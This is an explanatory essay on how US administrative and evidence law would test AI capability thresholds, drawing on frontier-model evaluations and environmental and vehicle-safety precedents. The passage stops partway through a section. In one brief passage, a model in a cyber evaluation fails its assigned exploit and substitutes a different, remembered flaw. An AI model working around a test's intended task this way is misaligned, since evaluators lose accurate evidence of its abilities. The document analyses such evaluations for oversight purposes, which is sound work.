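# How courts test the evidence behind AI threshold decisions: expert-evidence, reasoned-decision and information-quality standards

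## How AI test scores come to carry legal duties

An AI evaluation is a test that grades an AI model's output on a fixed set of tasks. The resulting evaluation score is usually the share of tasks the model completes. Researchers have long used these scores to compare models. More recently, governments and AI companies have begun to set thresholds above which a model gets extra safeguards, goes to a government agency for inspection, or is withheld from release. A developer who thinks such a decision too strict, or a member of the public who thinks it too lax, may want to dispute the test. Whether a court would consider the challenge depends on law developed for other kinds of evidence, such as laboratory assays, pollution models and medical testimony.

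AI threshold decisions have the same three parts as a drink-driving case. The breath-test reading is the score, the legal limit is the cut-off score at which the consequence begins, and the finding that the driver was over the limit is the threshold determination. A driver can accept the limit but argue that the machine was faulty, or accept the reading but argue that the limit is wrongly set, though the second argument is less likely to succeed. An AI model's score and the cut-off applied to it can likewise be disputed separately.

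### Counting computation and testing ability

Most statutes that single out the most powerful AI models identify them by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, not by test scores. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the "frontier" model laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

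A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a model as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) times the number of units of text it trains on. A model with 500 billion parameters and 35 trillion units of text would need 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹³), or about 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations. That is just over the American threshold and about ten times the European one.

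A developer can estimate a model's training computation before training starts, and two accountants with the same logs should roughly agree on the total. But the total is only indirect evidence of what the model can do, since better data or methods can produce a more capable model with the same computation. A legislature that writes a threshold of 10²⁶ operations into a statute has already inferred danger from computation, so the developer can mostly dispute only the count. Under a capability threshold, which depends on what a model can do, the inference of danger rests on the test instead of the statute, and someone has to defend it.

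### Where scores enter

In the EU, test scores are considered alongside computation when deciding whether an AI model poses systemic risk. Under Article 51 of the AI Act (as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu), a model falls into the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators judge with technical tools that include benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Annex XIII, *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* (as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), lists the criteria for the Commission's decision, starting with parameters, training data and computation, with benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities further down. *Recital 111* of the Act's preamble (on the European Commission's site) adds that thresholds and benchmarks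 should be "strong predictors" of capabilities and systemic risk, which comes close to requiring that they be valid. One proposal for meeting that standard, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* from the EU's Joint Research Centre, takes models' results on a varied set of existing benchmarks, extracts the few underlying dimensions along which they differ, and uses these as a general measure of capability.

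In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency determines which models meet that threshold. Developers who join the order's voluntary framework can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

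For now, scores matter most in developers' own safety frameworks, in which a company commits to stronger protections once a model reaches a stated level of ability. For example, in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report released with the model), Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, and chose its protections accordingly.

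### One determination: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, rated the model High for biology and chemistry, Critical for cybersecurity, and below High for self-improvement. Such ratings can change quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported in mid-November that Astra's successor had reached High for self-improvement too.

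The biology rating is the clearest example of how test scores lead to a determination. A High rating means that a model can give meaningful help to novices who want to create known severe threats. OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory know-how and compared each result with an "indicative threshold". Because the company trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, it calculated a second score that counts refusals as successes.

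| Test | Questions | Cut-off score and its origin | Astra's score | Score with refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of 36 virology experts | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80%, the experts' most common answers | 63.33% | 90.00% |
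| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 PhD experts | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counted three of the four tests as above the line and treated the model as High, as a precaution. Astra reached the line on the tacit-knowledge test only because the counting rule credited it with 16 of the 60 questions. Its plain score was well below 80%. The rule makes sense for a company that wants to err towards caution, since a model that refuses to answer may well know the answer. But if a regulator imposed a restriction based on the same figure, the developer could readily object that its model never gave those 16 answers. OpenAI also suspects that two of the three tests above the line are saturated (too easy to distinguish between current models) and may retire them.

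The cyber rating depends on what a model can do, not on a single percentage. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a general goal. In August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule this level out. By September 1, it had concluded from benchmarks and expert-supervised trials that Astra met the definition (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the protections, and limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

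### A rule with a number in it

None of these arrangements is quite a binding rule with a single numerical threshold, which would be the simplest case for a lawyer. In a hypothetical rule of that kind, a federal agency restricts the release of any model that completes at least 60% of a 200-task cyber benchmark, or 120 tasks. A developer's model completes 124 tasks (62%), so the restriction applies. It would not apply if the graders had marked five of those completed tasks as failures.

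Going from a score of 124 out of 200 to a ban on releasing the model to the public requires a chain of claims, each of which needs support. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a way to examine such chains, taken from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. Kane treats validity as a property of how someone interprets or uses a score, not of the test itself. Under his method, a person relying on a score first states exactly what they conclude from it, then makes a validity argument, which gives the reasons and evidence for each step. If the conclusion is a decision, the argument must show that a rule of the form "if the score is at least this, do that" serves its stated purpose. The same 200 tasks might therefore be good evidence that one model is better than another at finding software flaws, but poor evidence that either is too dangerous to release.

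A challenger can press on the chain in four places.

Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability named. The model in the hypothetical might have completed its 124 tasks because it can break into computer systems, or because the solutions were in its training data. OpenAI worried about this with ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, on which Astra scored 100%. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different, later flaw, and used that instead. OpenAI then built a set of 20 flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra still did much better on it than the company's previous model. That result answers a good part of the objection, and a challenger would want such an answer in writing.

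Contamination of this kind is fairly easy to look for, but it is harder to know whether a test labelled "cyber" measures cyber ability or something more general. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that tests with different labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, ranked models about as similarly as tests with the same label did. If the benchmarks measured distinct abilities, tests with the same label should agree more. A 60% threshold on a cyber benchmark may therefore be partly a threshold on general ability. Some abilities have no test at all. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

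A test is repeatable if running it again gives the same result. Measurement specialists usually call this reliability, but that word has a different meaning in the law of evidence. A model's output varies from run to run, so it can succeed at a task once and fail it the next time. Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, gave it ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. Under a rule restricting models that score at least 60% on that test, Astra would be restricted if one success counted as solving a scenario, but not if the score were the average success rate. Scores can also change because testers make mistakes. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the original run.

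Most benchmark designers have paid little attention to such variation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a review of benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The survey also warns against relying too heavily on a stable score, because a test can produce the same score every time and still miss much of the ability it is supposed to cover.

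Critics may say that a test overstates or understates what a model can do in real use. A developer will argue that it overstates the model's ability, because real targets have defences that test targets lack. This argument has some merit. In OpenAI's own trial, Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware but had no recorded success against fully hardened targets. These results do not necessarily conflict with OpenAI's, because the testers used different targets and set-ups. But OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on hardened targets, so anyone contesting the rating would compare the two sets of results.

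Those who think a determination is too lenient will argue that the tests understate what the model can do, and they can cite the developer. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because further training, longer runs or better supporting software might bring out more. If so, a model that completes 58% of the 200 tasks in the agency's laboratory could exceed 60% for a determined user.

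Three of the cut-offs in the table are set at the 80th percentile of a group of experts. That choice is understandable, but others were possible. The virologists' average of 22.1%, for example, would have given a lower cut-off. Where only 12 experts took the test, the 80th percentile depends on how two or three of them did that day. It is also not obvious that a model that outscores experts on written questions can get a novice through the laboratory work. For three newer tests, which bear on the Critical level in biology, OpenAI drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges in the card that for each test "setting an indicative threshold for this task is difficult". The agency in the hypothetical would have to explain why it chose 60% rather than 55% or 70%, and few benchmarks come with a reason for preferring one cut-off to another.

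### Who has to answer

Researchers can raise these questions about any benchmark, but nobody is obliged to answer. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) points out that even when a law requires evaluation, developers keep wide discretion over the prompts, the scoring method and the thresholds if the law doesn't specify what counts as valid evidence. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that regulators who rely on the resulting scores are assuming that the scores are informative about the underlying capability, which is the point in dispute.

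Three standards in US law could force an answer. Under the Administrative Procedure Act's arbitrary-and-capricious review, a court will set aside a federal agency's action if the action lacks a reasoned basis in the record that the agency had before it. The *Daubert* standard, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case and now part of Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, requires parties in court to show that their expert testimony rests on sound methods soundly applied and bears on the question at issue. The information-quality rules, which come from a 2000 statute and the guidelines under it, require federal agencies to ensure the quality of the information they publish and accept requests to correct it.

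The agency with the 60% rule would have to meet the reasoned-decision standard. It would also have to meet the information-quality standard if it published the scores, and the expert-evidence standard if an expert presented them at trial. OpenAI, by contrast, is not acting as an agency when it rates its own model under its own framework, and it is not a party in court until somebody sues.

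## What a reasoned decision must contain

If the developer sued the agency with the 60% rule in federal court, the judges would apply section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act. In the U.S. Code (2011), that section lists six grounds on which a court must set aside an agency's action. Three cover breaches of the Constitution, of the agency's statutory authority and of required procedure. Two apply only when the agency had to hold a formal hearing or when the court may try the facts afresh. Most disputes over a test would be decided on the remaining ground, which covers action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law".

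In recent cases the Supreme Court has said that an agency's action must be "reasonable and reasonably explained", so a decision can be arbitrary in law even if it wasn't made on a whim. In the cases that matter for a disputed test, most of the argument is about the explanation.

### The seat-belt studies

Much of what judges look for in an explanation comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983) (*State Farm*). The case was largely a dispute over what some field studies proved.

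In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered car makers to phase in "passive restraints", devices that protect people in a crash without any action on their part. Makers could fit airbags or automatic belts, which stay fastened to the door and need no buckling. The department's road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. It assumed that 60% of new cars would have airbags. By 1981 the manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and owners could permanently unhook most of these belts. NHTSA withdrew the requirement. It wrote that it could no longer reliably predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use, and that $1 billion was too much to spend on such an uncertain gain. State Farm, an insurer, challenged the withdrawal in court.

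NHTSA did have data from cars that Volkswagen and General Motors had already sold with detachable automatic belts. People in those cars wore their belts more than twice as often as people in cars with manual belts.

| Cars | Number sold | Ignition interlock | Use of manual belts | Use of automatic belts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Rabbit, 1975–80 | about 350,000 | yes | 34% | 84% |
| Chevrolet Chevette, 1978–79 | 8,000 | yes | 34% | 72% |
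| Chevrolet Chevette, 1980 | 13,000 | no | 31% | 70% |

The agency gave two reasons for not extending these figures to every car in the country. First, many of the cars had an interlock, which keeps the engine from starting while the belt is undone. Second, the buyers had chosen cars with this equipment, so they were not typical drivers, a common problem with studies of volunteers. The 1980 Chevettes weaken the first reason, because they had no interlock and belt use was still 70%. The Court did not question either reason. It held that whether the studies generalised was a matter for NHTSA's expertise, and one on which judges should be most hesitant to intrude.

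NHTSA still lost, because its doubts about the studies were not enough to support its decision. If the studies were unreliable, nobody had good evidence of a large rise in belt use, but that did not amount to evidence that there would be no rise. NHTSA had also not discussed an obvious reason to expect one. A driver must remember to fasten a manual belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reconnected, keeps working until someone unhooks it again. In NHTSA's own surveys, many people who went without belts had simply forgotten them or found them a bother. Between 20% and 50% of motorists wore belts some of the time, and inertia might increase belt use among them.

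The Court required NHTSA to consider whether occasional users would wear belts more, though it did not itself find that they would. It also required the agency to justify rescinding the rule without first looking for better evidence. Under *State Farm*, an agency may act despite serious uncertainty, but it must explain the evidence it has and how that evidence led to its choice, and merely citing "substantial uncertainty" is not enough.

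The airbag issue was easier. If the problem was that people could detach the belts, NHTSA could have required airbags, which it still described as effective, but it did not discuss that option at all. Nor had it separately considered belts that do not detach, which it had grouped with the unpopular interlock. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had to explain these gaps. Lawyers cite the case for how much explanation an agency must give, but the Court split five to four on that question when it came to detachable belts. The four, in an opinion by Justice Rehnquist, would have let NHTSA's treatment of those belts stand. They thought the explanation was "by no means a model" but good enough, and saw nothing improper in a new administration weighing the same uncertainties differently.

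The Court sent the matter back and left NHTSA free to withdraw the rule again if it gave better reasons. According to a later Department of Justice brief, the Secretary of Transportation instead adopted a new passive-restraint rule, phased in over four years from September 1986.

### Grounds, record and reasons

*State Farm* is also the source of a list of defects that challengers still plead. A court will normally find a rule arbitrary and capricious if the agency:

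- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider (it chose 60% because that figure would catch one disfavoured company's model);
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem (it never asked whether the answers to its tasks had leaked);
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it (it called the benchmark repeatable when its own reruns differed by 15 tasks);
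- reached a conclusion too implausible to put down to a difference of view or to expertise (it restricted a model as a hacking risk on the strength of a spelling test).

Both sides must also argue from the administrative record, the documents that the agency had before it when it acted. Judges can uphold the decision only for reasons that the agency itself gave, a requirement known as the *Chenery* rule after a 1947 Supreme Court decision. In *State Farm*, opponents of an airbags-only rule raised plausible objections, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and the risk of a public backlash. The Court would not accept these because NHTSA had never given them as reasons.

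Much of a dispute over a benchmark is therefore settled before anyone sues. If an agency doesn't check its tasks for leaks until after a developer sues, it normally can't rely on the result in that suit, and a developer that held back its own analysis is in much the same position. But judges will uphold a badly written decision if they can reasonably follow the agency's reasoning. The last sentence of section 706, in the U.S. Code's *Federal Administrative Procedure Act*, also requires them to take account of "prejudicial error", so a mistake that made no difference is not enough to overturn a decision.

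A court that sets aside the 60% determination decides only that the agency's reasons do not support its conclusion. The model may be as dangerous as the agency feared, and the agency can test it again, write a better explanation and impose the same restriction. Even so, the delay may be enough for a developer that plans to replace the model within a few months.

### Law and measurement

Judges defer to agencies on evidence, but no longer on what statutes mean. For forty years, under a 1984 precedent called *Chevron*, they accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was permissible. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to use independent judgment on whether an agency has stayed within its authority. *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that this raises the stakes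 of the old distinction between legal and factual issues, which can now decide a case. Under *Chevron*, how a judge classified an issue seldom mattered much. The comment cites a study by Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein of cases on two agencies, in which courts upheld the agency about 64% of the time in either kind of review.

Suppose that Congress had authorised the agency to restrict models with "advanced cyber capabilities". A judge would decide without deferring to the agency whether that phrase covers a model that can find flaws in software but can't turn them into working attacks, because that is a question about what the statute means. Whether the 200 tasks measure the ability to find flaws or to exploit them is a question about evidence, and the agency would get the same latitude on it that NHTSA got on its field studies. A developer therefore has good reason to present a complaint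 about the test as a complaint about the statute. It might argue that success in a laboratory with no defenders is not a "capability" as Congress meant the word. The agency would reply that this is an argument about construct validity presented as a legal one.

The line between legal questions and those left to the agency is not always clear. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that the meaning of "detailed" in an environmental statute is a legal question, but that whether a particular report is detailed enough is mostly a matter of fact and agency discretion. The *National Environmental Policy Act* comment objects that the Court dealt with this distinction in a few sentences and could as easily have defined "detailed" itself. The objection is fair, but it has less force for a benchmark, because a judge can assess how detailed a report is by reading it, but can't tell from reading 200 hacking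 tasks whether a model that solves them could break into a hospital's network.

### How far judges defer

Agencies can cite strong precedent when they ask judges to defer to their technical judgments. The Supreme Court decided *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1983) eighteen days before *State Farm*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently storing certain nuclear wastes would have no significant effect on the environment, a prediction about a period too long for anyone to observe. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, struck down the rule because it left no room to consider the uncertainties. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, and McChesney noted in *Vermont Yankee Revisited* (1983) that this was the second time it had reversed the D.C. Circuit over the same rule. The Court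 held that judges must be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise "at the frontiers of science".

A government lawyer defending an AI threshold would quote that phrase early, and it fits part of the case well. The agency's view that 62% on the benchmark means serious danger is a prediction in the *Baltimore Gas* sense, because nobody can observe in advance what a released model will do once millions of people use it. But whether the answers to some tasks were on the internet before training is a fact that someone can look up, so a judge has little reason to treat it as a prediction.

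The Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) goes further, at least for environmental reviews. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah, after preparing an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit set the approval aside because the board had not fully analysed the extra drilling and refining that the line might bring. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. The majority warned judges not to "micromanage" an agency's choices about how deeply to investigate, if those choices fall within a broad zone of reasonableness. It added that a brief explanation can still be a reasoned one, and that a gap in the report does not require a court to set aside the approval unless there is reason to believe that filling it might have changed the agency's decision.

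It is doubtful that much of this applies to a restriction on an AI model. The case arose under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an agency to prepare a report but puts no substantive limits on what it then decides. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) reads the majority as going beyond precedent within that field, but presumes that the ordinary standard still applies when an agency fails to consider relevant factors or to explain its action. J.B. Ruhl, writing for the American College of Environmental Lawyers (ACOEL), likewise concludes that the ruling does not affect review of the substantive decision under the agency's governing statute. In a footnote that would help a developer, the majority wrote that an applicant whom an agency turns down may ordinarily challenge the refusal as unreasonable, and that the environmental statute does not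 alter that inquiry. A developer whose model the agency has restricted looks much more like that applicant than like a neighbour of the railway.

Eleven months earlier, in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the Supreme Court had shown far less patience. The case concerned a federal plan to cut nitrogen-oxide pollution that drifts across state lines. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had worked out, for 23 states together, the level of spending beyond which further controls would improve the air little, and it required controls up to that level. Other courts then suspended decisions on which the plan depended, and 12 of the states dropped out. Those states accounted for over 70% of the emissions that the EPA had meant to address, which raised the question of whether the spending level was still right for the rest. Commenters had warned, in general terms, that the EPA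 might have to redo its analysis. The EPA responded by adding a clause that kept the plan in force for whichever states were left. Five justices thought that this sidestepped the concern. Justice Gorsuch wrote for them that "awareness is not itself an explanation," and the Court suspended the plan for the challengers while the litigation went on.

Justice Barrett, in dissent, found almost nothing in the comments about states dropping out. The closest was one sentence about a "new assessment and modeling", in a passage objecting to the order in which the EPA had made its decisions. By then the EPA had explained in full that it set its limits by what each type of plant could achieve at reasonable cost, so the number of states made no difference. The majority did not consider that explanation because it came after the rule. Fortin, in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*, describes the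 comment as "a single oblique reference" and argues that the judges substituted their own technical views for the agency's. That criticism is strong, and the ruling was only a provisional judgment about who was likely to win under the Clean Air Act's version of the standard, but an agency would still be rash to treat it as an exception.

Four justices were in the majority in both *Ohio* and *Seven County*, so they presumably saw no contradiction between the cases. The simplest explanation is that judges defer to an agency's view of a technical point once the agency has given one. In *Seven County*, the railway board had explained why it stopped its analysis where it did. The majority in *Ohio* thought the EPA had not addressed the point at issue at all.

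### Three records for one model

The developer's model completed 124 of the 200 tasks, or 62%. Suppose that before the agency decides, the developer tells it that the solutions to 12 of the tasks were online before the model was trained, and that the model completed all 12. Without those tasks, its score is 112 out of 188, or 59.6%, and the restriction would not apply. Suppose too that a court can review the determination, which is far from certain for many US decisions about AI.

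**The record contains no reply to the developer's letter.** The agency describes the benchmark, reports the 62% and imposes the restriction. A court should set the determination aside, and the case is not close. If the answers leaked, the score may measure memory rather than skill, and here the leaks could change the outcome. The letter is also far more specific than the comment that was enough to require a reply in *Ohio*. The record rule and *Chenery* bar the agency's lawyers from defending the determination in court with a new study in which the model does just as well on fresh tasks. *Baltimore Gas* does not help the agency either, because the agency has made no judgment about leaks to which a court could defer.

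The agency would have a better argument if only six tasks had leaked. Even if the model had completed all six, its score without them would be 118 out of 194, or 60.8%. Up to ten completed tasks could be removed and the model would still meet the 60% threshold, since 114 out of 190 is exactly 60%. A court might then treat the agency's silence as harmless, though it would be wiser for the agency to include this calculation in the decision than to rely on a judge to do it. The developer's case would also be harder if it had never raised the problem with the agency, because an agency need not anticipate every objection.

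This time the agency replies in one paragraph. It searched online for solutions to all 200 tasks and found them for 20, including eight that the model had failed and the developer had not mentioned. Without those 20 tasks, the model completed 112 of 180, or 62.2%, and the agency keeps the restriction.

This paragraph should survive review because a judge can follow the path from the evidence to the decision. Under *Seven County*, its brevity is not a defect. A critic could object that the search may have missed copies, or that the remaining 180 tasks may be easier than the original set or cover fewer kinds of attack. Under *State Farm*, the agency decides such questions, just as it decides whether the owners of Volkswagen Rabbits resemble other drivers.

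Suppose the agency had instead written that it was aware of concerns about leaked tasks and considered the benchmark sufficiently robust. That reply is about as short, but it should fail under *Ohio* because it contains no reason. Some judges would probably accept it, especially those who read *Seven County* as a general instruction to defer to agencies.

In a **full validity argument**, the agency follows all of Kane's method, with evidence on how it chose the tasks and checked them for leaks, how much scores varied when it reran the same model, how the results compare with attacks on defended systems, and why it set the threshold where it did. It would also have to address sampling error. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of all the tasks that the agency might have set, a score of 62% has a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200), or about 3.4 percentage points. That is nearly seven tasks,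 and the model is only four tasks above the threshold. The agency might answer that it would rather restrict a safe model than release a dangerous one. That is a policy choice, which a court should accept if the statute permits it.

Such a record should withstand nearly any challenge to the evidence, including from experts who would have built the test differently. The decision could still fail if the agency ignored its own results. For example, if models scoring between 60% and 65% had failed against every defended system in the agency's trials, but the agency restricted them as a danger to defended systems, its explanation would run counter to the evidence. The D.C. Circuit set aside a test for aluminium waste on broadly similar grounds in *Columbia Falls* (1998). Validating the test also cannot save a decision that rests on a misreading of the statute.

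The law does not require this much. The one-paragraph answer would be enough. It does not address whether the tasks measure cyber ability in particular, but it would not have to, because nobody had raised the point. A measurement specialist would consider that a low standard. A court can mainly require an agency to answer the objections people have put to it, so the quality of the evidence depends a good deal on the quality of the comments.

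### When a model marks the answers

Most legal scholarship on AI and reasoned decisions concerns agencies that use AI to make decisions, and little of it covers agencies that make decisions about AI. *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, Arvind Salem's 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review, is typical in its subject. It opens with an algorithm that Arkansas used to assess disabled patients, which cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". Salem argues that an agency relying on an AI model can't know which factors went into the output, so it can't show that it left out the factors Congress excluded. Asking the model to explain its output doesn't help, because the explanation may not give the real reasons.

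Human officials may also conceal why they decided as they did, and courts deal with this by policing procedure. Salem doubts that this will work for AI. Officials swear an oath, and whistleblower protections and disclosure laws encourage them to be candid, but no such safeguards apply to a model.

An agency that tests a model mostly avoids the difficulty. It needs to know what the model did with the tasks, not why, and it can put the transcripts in the record. The difficulty returns if the agency uses a second model to grade the answers. The developer in the hypothetical has a model four tasks over the threshold, and will want to know why the grading model passed five doubtful ones. Saying that the grading model scored them as complete doesn't explain why. The agency would need people to check those grades before it decided, and to write down what they found.

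## Regulatory tests that failed to match real conditions

The agency's short reply about leaked tasks would probably satisfy a court because the developer had no evidence that the 62% figure was wrong outside the laboratory. Companies challenging other official tests have sometimes had such evidence. The closest precedents concern industrial waste, crash dummies, lorry brakes and tyres, and the company won in several of them, even though judges usually defer to technical judgments.

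### A landfill in the laboratory

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a leaching test to decide whether many wastes are toxic. A laboratory grinds the waste into particles, mixes it with an acidic fluid and measures the contaminants in the resulting liquid. EPA designed the test to imitate a bad but plausible case, in which a company dumps its waste in a municipal landfill containing 5% industrial waste and 95% ordinary rubbish. In this scenario, the rotting rubbish produces acid, which draws toxins out of the industrial waste, and the toxins seep towards a drinking well 500 feet away. EPA set the limits at 100 times the drinking-water standard to allow for dilution on the way.

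In *Edison Electric Institute v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Cir. 1993), mining and electricity companies objected that their mineral wastes hardly ever went to municipal landfills. Two thirds of those landfills took in less than 8,000 tons a year, and for at least four kinds of mineral waste, the average facility produced more than that. EPA had acknowledged that these wastes were unlikely to come into contact with acid from decaying garbage. The companies added that in the arid West, the nearest well might be miles away.

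The court let EPA base its test on a single worst-case scenario for all wastes. But it held, citing *State Farm*, that the test must bear "some rational relationship" to the wastes EPA applies it to. EPA had shown that industrial waste in general ended up in municipal landfills, but it had no evidence that mineral waste ever did, or that mineral waste came into contact with acid anywhere else. The court sent the matter back to EPA for a fuller explanation.

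EPA needed little evidence to win the second time, in the D.C. Circuit's *Association of Battery Recyclers, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000). It showed that many mineral processors were near towns with landfills and produced small enough quantities of waste to use them. It also found 14 incidents in which mineral waste might have gone into a municipal landfill, but rated only two of them "likely". In one of those two, an eyewitness had seen smelter waste being dumped. The industry replied that nobody knew whether this waste was the regulated kind. The judges agreed that the evidence was inconclusive but upheld the test, because EPA had to show only that mineral waste could plausibly end up in municipal landfills.

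Two of the three judges reached the opposite result for waste from manufactured gas plants, which had stopped producing it about 40 years earlier. This waste could now reach a landfill only if somebody dug it up while cleaning an old site. EPA cited an industry handbook that listed municipal landfills as an option for non-hazardous waste, but the majority found not "a shred of evidence" that anyone had used the option or was likely to. It vacated the rule (cancelled its legal effect) for gas-plant waste. Judge Randolph, dissenting, pointed out that EPA had 14 incidents to cover all 358 types of mineral waste, and another 14 for gas-plant waste alone. The majority answered that nobody had specifically challenged the other types, and that dumping by working plants decades ago did not show what clean-up crews would do. Randolph's comparison is hard to dismiss, but the ruling shows the value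 of a narrow challenge. The companies that attacked the test across a whole industry lost, but the court required evidence specific to gas-plant waste when companies challenged the test for that one unusual waste.

### Columbia Falls

The D.C. Circuit's *Columbia Falls Aluminum Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1998) is a more important precedent than those two cases because it had measurements of what happened to the waste after disposal, which they lacked.

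Smelters make aluminium in steel pots with a carbon lining, which cracks after four to seven years. The old lining, called spent potliner, contains cyanide, arsenic and fluoride, and the industry produced at least 100,000 tonnes of it a year. In April 1996 EPA banned companies from putting it in landfills unless they first treated it to meet limits. EPA used the leaching test to define the limits for arsenic and fluoride.

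Reynolds Metals was the only company treating potliner at full scale. It crushed the material, mixed it with limestone and an alkaline mud called brown sand, heated the mixture in a kiln and buried the residue in a landfill at Gum Springs, Arkansas. The residue passed the leaching test. EPA then received measurements of the liquid actually draining from the landfill.

| Contaminant | Limit under the leaching test | Level in the landfill's liquid |
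|---|---|---|
| Arsenic | 5.0 mg/l | 6.55 mg/l |
| Fluoride | 48 mg/l | 2,228 mg/l |

Arsenic was about 30% over its limit and fluoride about 46 times over. The fluoride figure is somewhat uncertain because a footnote in the same opinion gives a September 1996 measurement of 45 mg/l, which would be just under the limit. But EPA described the levels in the landfill as "orders of magnitude" above what the test had predicted, and the judges relied at least as much on that admission as on any one number.

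The test failed to match real conditions because EPA had built it around acidic conditions in a landfill of mixed rubbish, whereas Reynolds buried its residue by itself. Nothing neutralised the alkali, and arsenic, cyanide and fluoride dissolve best in alkaline conditions. EPA acknowledged this in 1997 and conceded that the test was not a good model of how companies disposed of potliner, but kept it as the measure of compliance.

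The D.C. Circuit held that relying on a model is arbitrary if the model "bears no rational relationship to the reality it purports to represent". The judges allowed that a model need not fit every case perfectly, and that an agency need not justify it separately for every chemical. But the agency must examine the main assumptions even if nobody challenges the model, and must defend the model in full if somebody does. The court wrote that it could not "make sense of EPA's conclusion". EPA knew that some of the model's main assumptions were false for potliner and gave no reason for continuing to rely on them.

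EPA's best argument was that the Reynolds process still destroyed most of the cyanide and all of one group of organic pollutants. That may have been a reason to let Reynolds keep treating potliner, but it did not justify judging the results by an inaccurate test.

EPA also tried to keep the landfill data out of the case because the measurements came after the April 1996 rule. The usual record rule might have excluded them, but the court held that EPA had reopened the issue by publicly reconsidering the treatment standard in 1997, which brought the new data into the record. It added that the waste statute separately allows a late challenge based on new grounds. Comments from 1992 had mentioned alkaline wastes, but the judges thought them too weak to have alerted EPA to the problem, so early warnings contributed little to the manufacturers' victory.

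The court vacated both the treatment standard and the ban on landfilling untreated potliner, because Congress had intended the two to work together and a ban without a usable standard might have shut down aluminium production. The small manufacturers who sued therefore escaped a restriction by proving that the test was too lenient. They had a commercial reason to challenge the test, since Reynolds had nearly all the treatment capacity. The court offered EPA time to write an interim standard, and a later EPA document lists a new potliner rule dated September 24, 1998, less than six months after the decision.

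### Statutes that ask for more

Under ordinary review, EPA had to show only a rational relationship between its test and the waste. Some statutes set a higher standard for the test itself, and vehicle makers have won cases on that basis.

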